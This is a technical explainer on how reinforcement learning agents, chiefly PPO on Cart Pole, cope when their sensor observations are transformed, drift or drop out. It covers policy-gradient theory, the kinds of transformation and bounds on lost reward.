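# How reinforcement learning agents cope when their observations are transformed over time

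## Agents, observations and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent rarely has direct access to the situation it acts in, so it relies on observations such as camera images, joint angles or gauge readings. These observations can change while the task stays the same, for example when a camera slips on its mount, a sensor loses its calibration or an engineer reorders the columns of a data feed. A policy that worked before the change can then fail, and an agent that is still learning may recover slowly or never fully.

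*Cart Pole*, the Farama Foundation's software version of a problem described by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, is a standard teaching problem in which an agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart. At every time step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then takes one of two *actions*, pushing the cart left or right. The agent earns a *reward* of 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum total reward is 500.

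The *state*, written $s_t$, is the full physical situation at step $t$: everything that, together with the action, fixes the probabilities of what happens next. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

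$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a reward now.

### An observation function that changes

In Cart Pole, the simulator gives the agent the whole state in four numbers. Without the two velocities, a single observation would not show whether the pole is falling or righting itself. The general model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, which has states, actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function and an *observation function* $O(x \mid s)$, the probability that the agent receives observation $x$ in state $s$. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes two common ways to make up for the missing information. The agent can take in several recent observations together, as the Atari-playing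 agent DQN does with four video frames, or use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

This definition keeps $O$ the same for all time. Shen, Dai and Chen (2026), in *Breaking Feedback-Blindness*, give a version in which the observation function has a time index, and in which the transitions and rewards may vary as well. Observation drift is the narrower case where only the observation side varies. Let $x_t$ be the observation that the agent would have had, and $o_t$ the one it gets:

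$$x_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = g_t(x_t).$$

The map $g_t$ is the observation transformation. It is the identity, $g_t(x) = x$, before any change. The state, the reward and the effects of actions do not depend on $g_t$.

Suppose the angle sensor slips, so that every reading is 3 degrees too far to the right. An upright pole now appears to lean right, and a policy trained on true readings pushes right to catch it, which tips the real pole to the left. Reversing the sign of the readings is worse, because each correction then increases the lean. The 12-degree limit still applies to the true angle.

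Neither fault makes the task harder in principle. Both transformations are invertible, so a policy that first recovered the original observation, $\pi(a \mid g_t^{-1}(o))$, would get the same reward as the old policy. But the best policy, as a function of the observations the agent actually receives, now changes over time.

### The policy gradient

Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy as a neural network $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A policy-gradient method runs the policy for a while, uses what followed each action to estimate which direction of change in $\theta$ would raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, and moves $\theta$ in that direction. The update makes actions that turned out better than usual more probable and the others less probable.

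Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the result on which this rests:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Changing the policy changes how often the agent visits each state, yet the formula contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}$. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient from the states it meets while following its current policy. The theorem applies to a single decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards do not change.

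In practice, programs use a slightly different form. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the sum over actions becomes an average over the actions that the agent took, and the estimate is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big].$$

The *advantage* $A = Q - V$ is the value $Q$ of this action minus $V$, the average value of the state under the policy. Subtracting $V$ does not change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities sum to one and so their derivatives sum to zero. But it can make the gradient estimate much less noisy.

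An agent that has no access to the state has to put its observation into this formula in place of $s_t$, and the smallest possible policy is enough to show why that matters. Let a single weight $w$ act on the angle reading $o$, positive when the pole leans right, and let the agent push right with probability $\sigma(wo)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Then

$$\nabla_w \log \pi(\text{right} \mid o) = \big(1 - \sigma(wo)\big)\, o,$$

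so the reading itself is a factor in the update. Start from $w = 0$, where both pushes have probability one half. The pole leans right by 0.1 radians, the agent pushes right, and the advantage is +1. With a true sensor this sample contributes +0.05. With a sign-reversed sensor, the same push in the same physical situation with the same advantage contributes −0.05. A batch with equal numbers of both teaches the agent nothing, and no choice of $w$ could suit both halves, since the same reading calls for opposite pushes.

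### PPO and what it assumes about its data

The plain estimate supports one update per batch of experience, which wastes data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that makes several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* after finding that repeated steps on the same data with the plain objective often damaged the policy.

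PPO works in a loop. Several copies of the agent run the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, for a fixed number of steps. The program computes an advantage estimate for each step and then makes several passes over the batch, adjusting $\theta$ as it goes. The adjusted policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and collection starts again with fresh data. The advantage estimates come from a second learned function, the critic, which predicts $V$. Each step has an error

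$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and $\hat A_t$ adds up this error and the later ones, $\delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the later errors fade.

To keep track of how far the policy has moved, PPO uses the *probability ratio*

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which equals 1 before the first update. Let $\bar\rho_t$ be the clipped ratio: it equals $\rho_t$ but never goes below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the *clip range*. PPO maximises the clipped objective

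$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \bar\rho_t \hat A_t)\big],$$

so each sample contributes the smaller of an unclipped and a clipped product.

In one example, $\epsilon = 0.2$, the old policy gave a push to the right probability 0.5, the agent pushed right, and the advantage was +2. If updates raise the probability to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1 and the sample contributes 2.2 to the objective, so raising the probability further still increases the contribution. At probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the contribution is 2.4. Above that, the contribution stays at 2.4. At probability 0.7, for example, the unclipped product is 2.8 and the clipped product is 2.4, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. The gradient from this sample is then zero, so the sample no longer acts to raise the probability. If other samples in the batch instead lower the probability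 to 0.35, the ratio is 0.7, the unclipped product is 1.4 and the clipped product is 1.6. The objective uses the unclipped product, which still has a gradient, so the sample still acts to raise the probability. With a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8.

Clipping makes a large difference on ordinary benchmarks. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or any other penalty it was −0.39, which was negative because of one task, the half cheetah. These tasks do not transform their observations midway, though. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, also points out that clipping limits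 the incentive to move the ratio but does not bound the ratio itself. All samples share one set of weights, so an update driven by some samples can push the ratios of others past the limit.

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) writes the clipped objective as an expectation over state-action pairs drawn from the old policy. This assumes that the actions come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and that the states are a representative sample of those the policy encounters in one unchanging process. As $\theta$ changes during the passes over a batch, the ratio compensates for the difference in action probabilities at a given state, but the objective does not compensate for a change in what the agent observes in that state.

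How a change of $g_t$ breaks the assumption depends on when it comes. If it comes in the middle of a batch, some samples have the old meaning and some the new, and they can cancel as in the one-weight example. The change also distorts the error $\delta_t$ at the step that straddles it. Suppose the critic values the current state at 50 and would value the next at 51, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a $\delta_t$ of about +1.5. If the transformed reading makes the critic output 30 for the next state instead, $\delta_t$ becomes −19.3. A good push is then treated as a bad one, and through $\lambda$ part of that error spreads to the steps before it.

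If the change falls between two batches, the new batch is still consistent, because the current policy collected all of it under a single observation function. But the policy starts from an update fitted to observations that the agent will not receive again, and a ratio near 1 on those observations does not bound how the policy behaves on the new ones. The critic's value estimates are also inaccurate, so the first advantage estimates are poor.

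PPO discards each batch after use, so contaminated data alone cannot explain a recovery that takes hundreds of iterations. The cause must be mostly in what the agent carries over, chiefly its weights. One candidate is plasticity loss, a network's reduced ability to learn something new after earlier training. Under gradual drift, every batch is contaminated to some degree, though the mismatch within each batch may be tiny.

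### Fixed policies and learning agents

The parameters of a *fixed policy* no longer change, while a *learning agent* still updates its parameters when the observations change. Results for one are weak evidence about the other, and the two need different measures.

For a fixed policy, the natural measure is the share of reward kept, which is the average return with transformed observations divided by the average return before the transformation. A cart-pole policy that falls from 500 to 150 keeps 30 percent. Running the policy for longer will not improve that figure unless the policy has some memory it can use to adjust. Even random pushing gets some reward in Cart Pole, because every step gives a reward of 1, so it is often useful to subtract the random policy's average return from both returns before dividing. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed a similar measure, the average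 return of a policy over a set of perturbed test environments. They treated the ability to adapt to a stream of changing perturbations as a separate notion of robustness.

For a learning agent, the share of reward kept just after the change is a poor guide to how well it copes. Two agents might both drop from a reward of 500 to 20, after which one returns to 500 in 50,000 steps and the other settles at 300 in 20,000. The first recovers more reward but takes longer, so an experiment has to report both the recovery time and the reward reached after recovery. Measuring recovery time requires a threshold fixed in advance, much like the 2019 paper's measure of data efficiency, which is the smallest amount of data with which training passes a set level of performance. It also requires a comparison between a *warm start*, which keeps the old weights after the change, and a *reset* baseline, which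 begins again from fresh ones. If the warm start takes longer to reach the threshold, its earlier training has slowed its learning.

Recovery by learning also presupposes that reward keeps arriving, which is not a given once a system leaves the laboratory.

### Where observations change in practice

Many everyday faults fit the form $o_t = g_t(x_t)$. A miscalibrated gauge adds an offset or rescales the reading, and a stuck sensor replaces one entry with a constant. A knocked camera suddenly shifts and rotates the whole image, while wear changes $g_t$ gradually.

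Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave an early general statement of the problem in a 2019 paper. Their nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators include partial observability, which can make a system appear to change over time or behave randomly. A machine usually has no reading for the wear on its joints or the buildup in its pipes, so the agent sees only that a pump responds less than it did, or that two supposedly identical robots behave differently. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also point out that real systems have no separate training environment, so an agent may be learning on a machine as it ages.

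Those examples mostly concern the machine itself. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) also considered sensors, which may be worn, uncalibrated or broken without the agent being told which. They simulated sensors that stick at their last value or drop out and send a default, varying how often this happened and for how long, on a cart-pole task and three walking robots. Both faults clearly lowered final performance. Adding inputs of pure noise lowered it far less, and agents still reached the best performance on three of the four tasks.

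The sensor faults came and went throughout training, so the experiments measure learning under intermittent failure, not recovery from a lasting change. The team tested D4PG and DMPO but not PPO, because they thought the extra insight would not justify the environmental impact of thousands more runs. D4PG learns from a store of old experience, whereas PPO discards each batch after using it, so the D4PG results may not apply to PPO.

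Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the fixed policy and the learning agent separately in further experiments on physical changes. When they altered properties such as the length of the pole under a converged D4PG policy, the policy failed completely in many settings. When they varied a property from episode to episode during training, learning slowed as the range widened. In the hardest cart-pole setting, the length ranged from 0.3 to 3.0, against a default of 1.0. Changing the pole's length changes the effect of a push, so this is not an observation transformation in the sense used above. However, one of their schedules would also suit a sensor. The value rises gradually over many episodes and then resets, like equipment that wears and is then repaired.

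## Kinds of observation change

Some transformations destroy information in the observations, while others only rearrange it, so that the original observations can in principle be fully recovered. An agent's options also depend on how fast the change happens, whether the old conditions return, and whether the agent is told that a change has occurred.

### Four changes to a two-number observation

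Different transformations can have very different effects, even on a policy with only two weights. Suppose the policy multiplies the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.5, adds the results to get a score, and pushes right when the score is positive. For the observation (0.10, −0.06), the score is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, so the policy pushes right.

| Transformation | Observation received | Score | Push | Change that restores the old score |
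|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.10, −0.06) | 0.07 | Right | None needed |
| Double both values | (0.20, −0.12) | 0.14 | Right | Weights (0.5, 0.25) |
| Flip both signs | (−0.10, 0.06) | −0.07 | Left | Weights (−1, −0.5) |
| Swap the values | (−0.06, 0.10) | −0.01 | Left | Weights (0.5, 1) |
| Subtract 0.08 from the first | (0.02, −0.06) | −0.01 | Left | Add 0.08 to the score |

The changes in the last column restore the original score for every observation, not just this one. Each transformation is therefore easy to undo, but three of the four make the unmodified policy push the wrong way.

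Doubling is harmless only because the threshold is zero. If the policy pushed right only above 0.10, it would push left before the doubling and right after it. Unequal scaling can also reverse the action. For example, multiplying only the second reading by 4 gives a score of 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Flipping both signs reverses every decision. The offset lowers each score by 0.08, so it reverses only decisions whose score was between 0 and 0.08. This can still affect many decisions, because a policy that balances a pole well keeps it near the vertical, where scores are close to zero.

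### Why an invertible transformation need not cost anything

The slipped and reversed angle sensors made Cart Pole no harder in principle, because a policy could first undo the transformation. The same holds for any invertible $g$. In every situation, the policy $\pi(a \mid g^{-1}(o))$ gives each action the same probability as the old policy did, so every sequence of states, actions and rewards is as likely as before. Conversely, any policy on the transformed observation $o$ corresponds to a policy on the original $x$ with the same return, so the transformation cannot raise the best possible return either.

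*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) contains a more general theorem of this kind. If a map from one decision process to another preserves rewards and transitions, then any policy for the second process has a counterpart in the first with the same value, even if the map merges equivalent states. An invertible transformation is the special case in which the map merges no states and leaves the actions unchanged.

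An ideal agent that knows $g$ therefore loses nothing, but one that does not may lose reward while it learns $g$, and again each time $g$ changes. If an agent still performs worse long after a single invertible change, the cause is the learner's network, its inherited weights or the way it explores and updates.

For many networks a good solution is even close at hand. Take a network whose first layer computes $Wx + b$, with a separate weight from every input to every unit, and let the transformation be $o = Ax + c$ with an invertible matrix $A$. This covers swaps, shuffles, sign flips, rescaling and offsets. A new first layer with

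$$W' = WA^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - WA^{-1}c$$

produces exactly the old outputs, and every later layer can stay as it was. The learner's difficulty is to find these weights by policy-gradient updates, which change all the layers at once.

A transformation that is invertible in theory can lose information when applied to real sensor data. Doubling the brightness of an image can be undone by halving it, but if pixel values stop at 255, then 200 and 250 both become 255 and can no longer be told apart. Rotating a square image by 10 degrees also loses information, because it cuts off the corners and blends neighbouring pixels, whereas rotating it by 90 degrees only moves the pixels.

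Changing the colours in an observation does not always remove information. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) trained agents in Jelly Bean World, a grid world in which the agent sees an 11-by-11 image centred on itself. It earns +1 for collecting a green item and −1 for a red one. One of their variants swaps the green of the good items with the white of the background. Repeating the swap restores the image, so no information is lost, although what the agent had learned about green no longer applies. They write that changing the colours of items and background "entirely disregards information", which would be true if red and green items both turned grey, but is not true of this swap.

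A transformation can lose information without doing harm if the task does not need that information. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng et al., 2021) describes an environment by a hidden state plus separate factors for changes in the observation function, the transitions and the rewards. If only the observation function changes, the best policy as a function of the hidden state stays the same. The paper's example is a change of colour in Cart Pole. A greyscale camera would discard colour but still show the angle of the pole. The agent must still infer the hidden state from the new images, and the result does not make that easier.

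### Noise and dropout

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning as their environment changes, states that a single observation is enough to identify the state if no two states can produce the same observation. An invertible transformation preserves this property, but random noise usually breaks it. If a sensor measures a pole's angle with an error of up to 1 degree either way, a reading of 2 degrees may come from any true angle between 1 and 3 degrees, so the agent cannot recover the true angle from that reading alone. Averaging several readings helps if the errors are independent and the pole does not move much between readings.

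Sensor dropout is more severe because it removes information. Suppose the angle sensor in Cart Pole fails and sends 0. Poles leaning 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right now give the same angle reading. The two cases may need opposite pushes, but if the other three readings also match, a policy that uses only the current observation has to treat them alike, even when the failure is known.

Memory can partly replace the missing reading. If the last good angle was 0.10 radians, the angular velocity is 0.5 radians per second and a step lasts 0.02 seconds, the angle one step later is about 0.11 radians. The agent can repeat this calculation at each step from the velocity readings, but the errors accumulate, so the estimate becomes less useful as the gap grows. Even an ideal agent may earn a lower return with a dead sensor, so a loss of reward under dropout is not by itself evidence of poor learning.

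### Spatial structure

Rotation, colour exchange and pixel shuffling can all be invertible, but they change an image in very different ways. A 90-degree rotation keeps neighbouring pixels next to each other. A colour exchange leaves the position and shape of every object unchanged. A fixed shuffle moves each pixel to a new place, which scatters the parts of every object.

Shuffling the pixels is a problem for agents that take images as input because they usually have convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image. These filters work because nearby pixels tend to be related. After a shuffle, the filters still run, but each one covers a handful of unrelated pixels. Reordering the first layer's weights cannot undo the shuffle either, because a convolutional layer has no separate weight for each pixel.

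Shuffles are also much harder to identify than rotations. An agent that knew only that its view had been rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees would have four possibilities to distinguish, while the 121 pixels of an 11-by-11 image have about $8 \times 10^{200}$ possible orders. The four numbers in Cart Pole have only 24 possible orders, and no spatial arrangement for a shuffle to destroy.

### Timing and warning

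The same transformation can occur at different speeds. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes piecewise change, with stable periods between jumps, from gradual change, whose size never exceeds a constant times the elapsed time.

A gradual change can lose information partway through even if its end point loses none. Suppose a fault slowly blends two channels until each carries the other's value. Halfway through, both carry the average, so (0.10, −0.06) and (0.06, −0.02) both arrive as (0.02, 0.02). The halfway stage is therefore not invertible, although the finished swap is. Similarly, a gain that slides from 1 to −1 passes through 0, where the reading is always 0.

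What an agent should remember depends on whether old conditions return. Steinparz and colleagues switched the observations between the original and altered versions every 500,000 steps, so an agent that retained its old solution could reuse it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their recent history while their weights stay fixed. It notes that an agent using only recent evidence can do very well when old conditions never return, and one that keeps everything can do well when they do. It recommends testing each memory mechanism both where old information should be discarded and where it should be reused.

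An agent that is told the exact transformation can invert it immediately. One that is told only when the change happens knows that its readings have a new meaning, but not what that meaning is. An agent that is told nothing, like those in the experiments by Steinparz and colleagues, has to infer the change from what happens after it acts.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive $o = s + b$, where the unknown offset $b$ is constant within an episode but differs between episodes, as when a robot's joints are recalibrated each day. A reading of 0.05 may be a true 0.05 with no offset, or a true 0.02 with an offset of 0.03, and the agent can't tell which from a single observation. But the offset cancels in the difference between successive observations, so the agent knows how far it has moved.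 In the paper's maze example, an agent moves north for three steps and hits a wall. It must have started three steps south of a wall, which leaves four candidate regions. To work this out, the agent needs to remember its actions and observations.

Sometimes the agent needs a memory of rewards too. In Jelly Bean World, red and green items are equally common, so if the two colours were swapped in the image, the stream of images would look much the same. Only the reward for collecting an item would reveal the change, and even then the agent could not tell whether the colours or the rewards had changed. Run and Ding call such changes latent and confounded, because several explanations fit the same observations. Shen and colleagues give a formal version of the problem, in which two histories with identical observations can require different actions if past actions brought different rewards.

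The first two properties in the table below belong to the transformation itself. The other three depend on circumstances, so their entries describe typical cases.

| Transformation | Invertible? | Keeps spatial structure? | Sudden or gradual? | Do old conditions return? | Is the agent told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | Yes, for a square image | Yes | Sudden | If someone turns the camera back | Rarely |
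| Colour swap | Yes, if no two colours merge | Yes | Sudden | If someone restores the setting | Rarely |
| Pixel shuffling in a fixed order | Yes | No | Sudden | If someone restores the order | Possibly, after a software change |
| Scaling | Yes, unless the factor is 0 or readings saturate | Yes | Gradual with wear, sudden with new units | After recalibration | Often, for new units |
| Constant offset | Yes, unless readings saturate | Yes | Sudden | After recalibration | Rarely |
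| Random noise | No | Yes, if weak | Either | When the interference stops | Rarely |
| Sensor dropout | No | Yes, for the surviving readings | Sudden | Usually, when the signal returns | If the sensor reports its fault |

### When a turned view looks like new physics

A 90-degree rotation of the view is much harder for the agent to recognize as an observation transformation than for an engineer who can see the camera. For example, an agent might receive its position on a grid as (column, row), where the action "up" adds 1 to the row. Turning the view clockwise sends $(c, r)$ to $(r, -c)$. When the agent chooses "up" at (0, 0), it moves to (0, 1) but receives (1, 0). To the agent, "up" now appears to move it right, and "right" appears to move it down.

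The general rule follows from turning both observations back and applying the old transition probabilities $P$:

$$P'(o' \mid o, a) = P\big(g^{-1}(o') \mid g^{-1}(o), a\big).$$

The reward changes in the same way, with $R'(o,a) = R(g^{-1}(o), a)$. These formulas hold when a single observation identifies the state. When it does not, the same reasoning applies to whole histories, with $g^{-1}$ applied to every observation.

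An agent's data consist only of observations, actions and rewards, so while $g$ stays fixed, they are the same as the data from an untransformed environment with transition rules $P'$ and rewards $R'$. Steinparz and colleagues describe their rotation in these terms, saying that it preserves the colours and locations of the items but shifts the dynamics of the environment.

In Cart Pole the equivalence becomes especially simple. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, use the fact that the task is symmetric: mirroring the state and exchanging left and right leaves the physics unchanged. If $L$ mirrors the state and $K$ exchanges the two pushes, then

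$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P\big(L[s'] \mid L[s], K[a]\big).$$

Mirroring flips the sign of all four readings. If a sensor fault does the same, then $g = L$, and combining the two formulas gives $P'(o' \mid o, a) = P(o' \mid o, K[a])$, which is ordinary Cart Pole with the left and right pushes exchanged. So an agent with four reversed sensors gets the same data as one with working sensors and a reversed motor.

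Steinparz and colleagues reversed the motor in one of their Cart Pole experiments and classed this as a change in dynamics. They also doubled the pole's length and the cart's mass, and flipping the signs of the readings would not imitate these two changes.

Many changes in dynamics cannot be described as invertible observation changes, because an invertible transformation relabels observations without changing the underlying transition probabilities. For example, if a push that always worked begins to fail one time in five, no relabelling can account for the new randomness. A change in dynamics can also lower the best possible return, which an invertible observation change cannot do. The distinction matters to engineers because they can correct a known observation change by applying $g^{-1}$ to each observation before passing it to the old policy.

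Whether a rotation counts as a change in dynamics also depends on how one defines the state. In a Pong example, Huang and colleagues list screen rotation among the factors a policy must adapt to, although their own definitions exclude any factor that affects only observations. The example is consistent with the definitions if the hidden state uses screen coordinates, because a rotation then changes how the ball moves in those coordinates.

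The moment of change can give an observation change away. When a camera turns, the whole image jumps in a way that no action explains, whereas reversing a motor leaves the image where it was. Under gradual drift there is a tiny jump at every step, since the rule becomes

$$P'_t(o' \mid o, a) = P\big(g_{t+1}^{-1}(o') \mid g_t^{-1}(o), a\big).$$

If the angle sensor's offset grows steadily, for instance, the pole appears to move slightly faster or slower than the angular velocity reading indicates. An agent that compares successive observations could notice the mismatch if it is large enough to stand out from the noise.

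### Covariate shift and concept shift

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, distinguishes *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, from *concept shift*, where the same input gets a different right answer. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between virtual and real drift in reinforcement learning. Its example is a robot that earns a reward for touching certain objects. The drift is virtual if a new kind of object appears that the robot should leave alone, and real if touching a familiar object now brings punishment. Virtual drift also arises without any fault, because an agent visits different situations as its policy improves and so receives different observations.

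If the best action is treated as the right answer, an observation transformation can be either a covariate shift or a concept shift. Doubling both readings in the two-weight example is a covariate shift, because it changes the inputs but not the best action for any given reading. Flipping the signs is a concept shift. The best action for the reading (0.10, −0.06) used to be a push to the right, but with reversed sensors the true values are (−0.10, 0.06), so the best action is a push to the left. In both cases, the best action for each true state stays the same.

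When observations are images, whether one policy can work both before and after a change depends on whether the old and new images overlap. If every object turns a colour the agent has never seen, no old image comes to require a different action, and one network could in principle learn both colour schemes. If the camera turns in a world with randomly scattered items, the new view looks like an ordinary view of some other part of that world, so the same image can call for different actions before and after the turn. If the camera keeps turning back and forth, a fixed policy that uses only the current image cannot be right in both positions. The agent has to relearn after every turn, or remember enough of its recent actions and their results to work out which way the camera is facing.

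## What happens to a fixed policy when its inputs change

When observations change, a fixed policy's reward depends on how its existing weights respond to the new inputs. Even a change that alters only a few actions can greatly reduce reward, because each action also affects which situations the policy faces next.

### How small errors accumulate

If the angle sensor reads 3 degrees too far to the right, a Cart Pole policy that responds only to the pole's angle will keep the reading near zero and so hold the real pole about 3 degrees left of vertical. To maintain that lean, the cart must keep accelerating at $9.8 \tan 3^\circ \approx 0.51$ metres per second squared. Starting from rest at the centre, it reaches the 2.4-metre limit after about 3.1 seconds, or 153 steps of 0.02 seconds. The policy earns a total reward of about 150 instead of 500, although the pole never comes close to falling.

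A policy that also uses the cart's position could resist the drift, but only by acting in unfamiliar conditions. After two seconds the cart is a metre from the centre and moving at a metre per second. A well-trained policy spends nearly all its time near the centre at low speed, so training has done little to shape the network's outputs for a fast cart. The policy's next actions may be poor even if an engineer repairs the sensor at that moment.

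How much this matters depends on whether the task allows recovery. Suppose a change makes the policy choose the wrong push on a random 1 percent of steps. The chance of making no wrong push in 500 steps is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. If every wrong push ended the episode, the average reward would be about 98. If later pushes always corrected the error, it would still be 500. The 3-degree offset is harmful because its errors all point the same way, whereas random errors to the left and right partly cancel.

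### A worst-case bound

A standard result, the performance difference lemma, turns this reasoning into a bound. Let $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in true state $s$ once the transformation is in place, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability before. The lemma compares their expected returns from the same starting state:

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

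The proof uses the fact that the advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals, on average, $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, each $V^\pi(s_t)$ after the first cancels with the matching term from the step before, which leaves the new policy's return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, the old policy's expected return.

Now suppose that in every state the change shifts the action distribution by at most $e$ in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. With only two pushes, this is the change in the probability of pushing right. Because the old policy's average advantage in any state is zero,

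$$\sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s) A^\pi(s,a) = \sum_a \big(\tilde\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big) Q^\pi(s,a).$$

If every reward lies between 0 and $R$, then $Q^\pi$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so this sum is at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The discount weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$|J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{eR}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 100. The largest possible return is also $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the policy could lose its entire return without exceeding the bound. The same is true whenever $e$ is at least $1-\gamma$.

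The squared factor reflects a real danger. In a task where the right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 and ends all further reward, a policy that is always right has a return of 100. If it begins to err with probability 0.001 per step, its return falls to about 90.9, a loss of 9.1 against a bound of 10. With an error probability of 0.01, the return falls to about 50. But if a wrong action loses only that step's reward, an error probability of 0.01 lowers the return to 99.

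Many tasks are closer to the case where the policy can recover from a bad action. The proof allows a single action to decide the whole future, whereas a bad push in Cart Pole usually does no harm if the next few correct it. The bound also uses the largest change in the policy's actions in any state, even if the policy rarely visits that state.

The bound is even less informative for a deterministic policy. In each state, such a policy either keeps its action or changes it completely, so $e$ is 1 if the action changes in even one state, and the bound becomes 10,000. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) prove a related bound in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, using the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between two action distributions. Their bound contains the same squared factor, and its constant is about 14,000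 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are no larger than 1 in size.

### PPO with failing sensors

A bound is more useful when it accounts for properties of the fault and the network. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis et al., 2026) derives such a bound for sensor dropout and measures how PPO policies of different designs perform when sensors drop out.

In their failure model, each sensor switches at random between working and failed. Sensors also belong to groups, and each group switches in the same way, as if its members shared a cable or power supply. A reading gets through only if both the sensor and its group are working. The long-run probability of this is

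$$\pi_x = \frac{p_{\text{recover}}}{p_{\text{fail}} + p_{\text{recover}}} \cdot \frac{p^{\text{group}}_{\text{recover}}}{p^{\text{group}}_{\text{fail}} + p^{\text{group}}_{\text{recover}}}.$$

The experiments use three sensor groups. At each step, a working sensor fails with probability 1 percent and a working group with probability 55 percent, while failed sensors and groups each recover with probability 90 percent. The formula then gives $0.99 \times 0.62 \approx 0.61$, so about 61 percent of readings get through. The paper describes its 60 percent figure as a recovery rate, but the figure matches the share of readings received, and the paper's own formula for the recovery rate gives 81 percent.

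The failures are very short under these settings, although the paper describes them as persistent. A failed group has a 90 percent chance of returning at the next step, so outages last 1.1 steps on average and only one in a hundred lasts three or more. The experiments therefore test flickering sensors, where the last good reading is nearly always one or two steps old. A sensor that fails for a whole episode would be a much harder test of memory.

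For the bound, let $S$ be the discounted sum of the losses from choosing each action on incomplete readings. Its average $\mu_S$ satisfies

$$\mu_S \le \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma} \sum_i (1-\pi_{x,i})\, \bar h_i.$$

Here $L_\pi$ bounds how quickly the action distribution changes with the readings, $L_Q$ bounds how quickly the expected return changes with the action, and $\bar h_i$ is the average size of reading $i$. The size of a reading matters because a failed sensor sends 0 instead, which changes the input by the size of the missing reading. Halving every sensor's downtime halves this bound on the average loss.

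A single run can be unluckier than average. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S \le \mu_S + C_{\max} \min\left\{ \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} + \frac{4}{3}\tau\ln\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \right\}.$$

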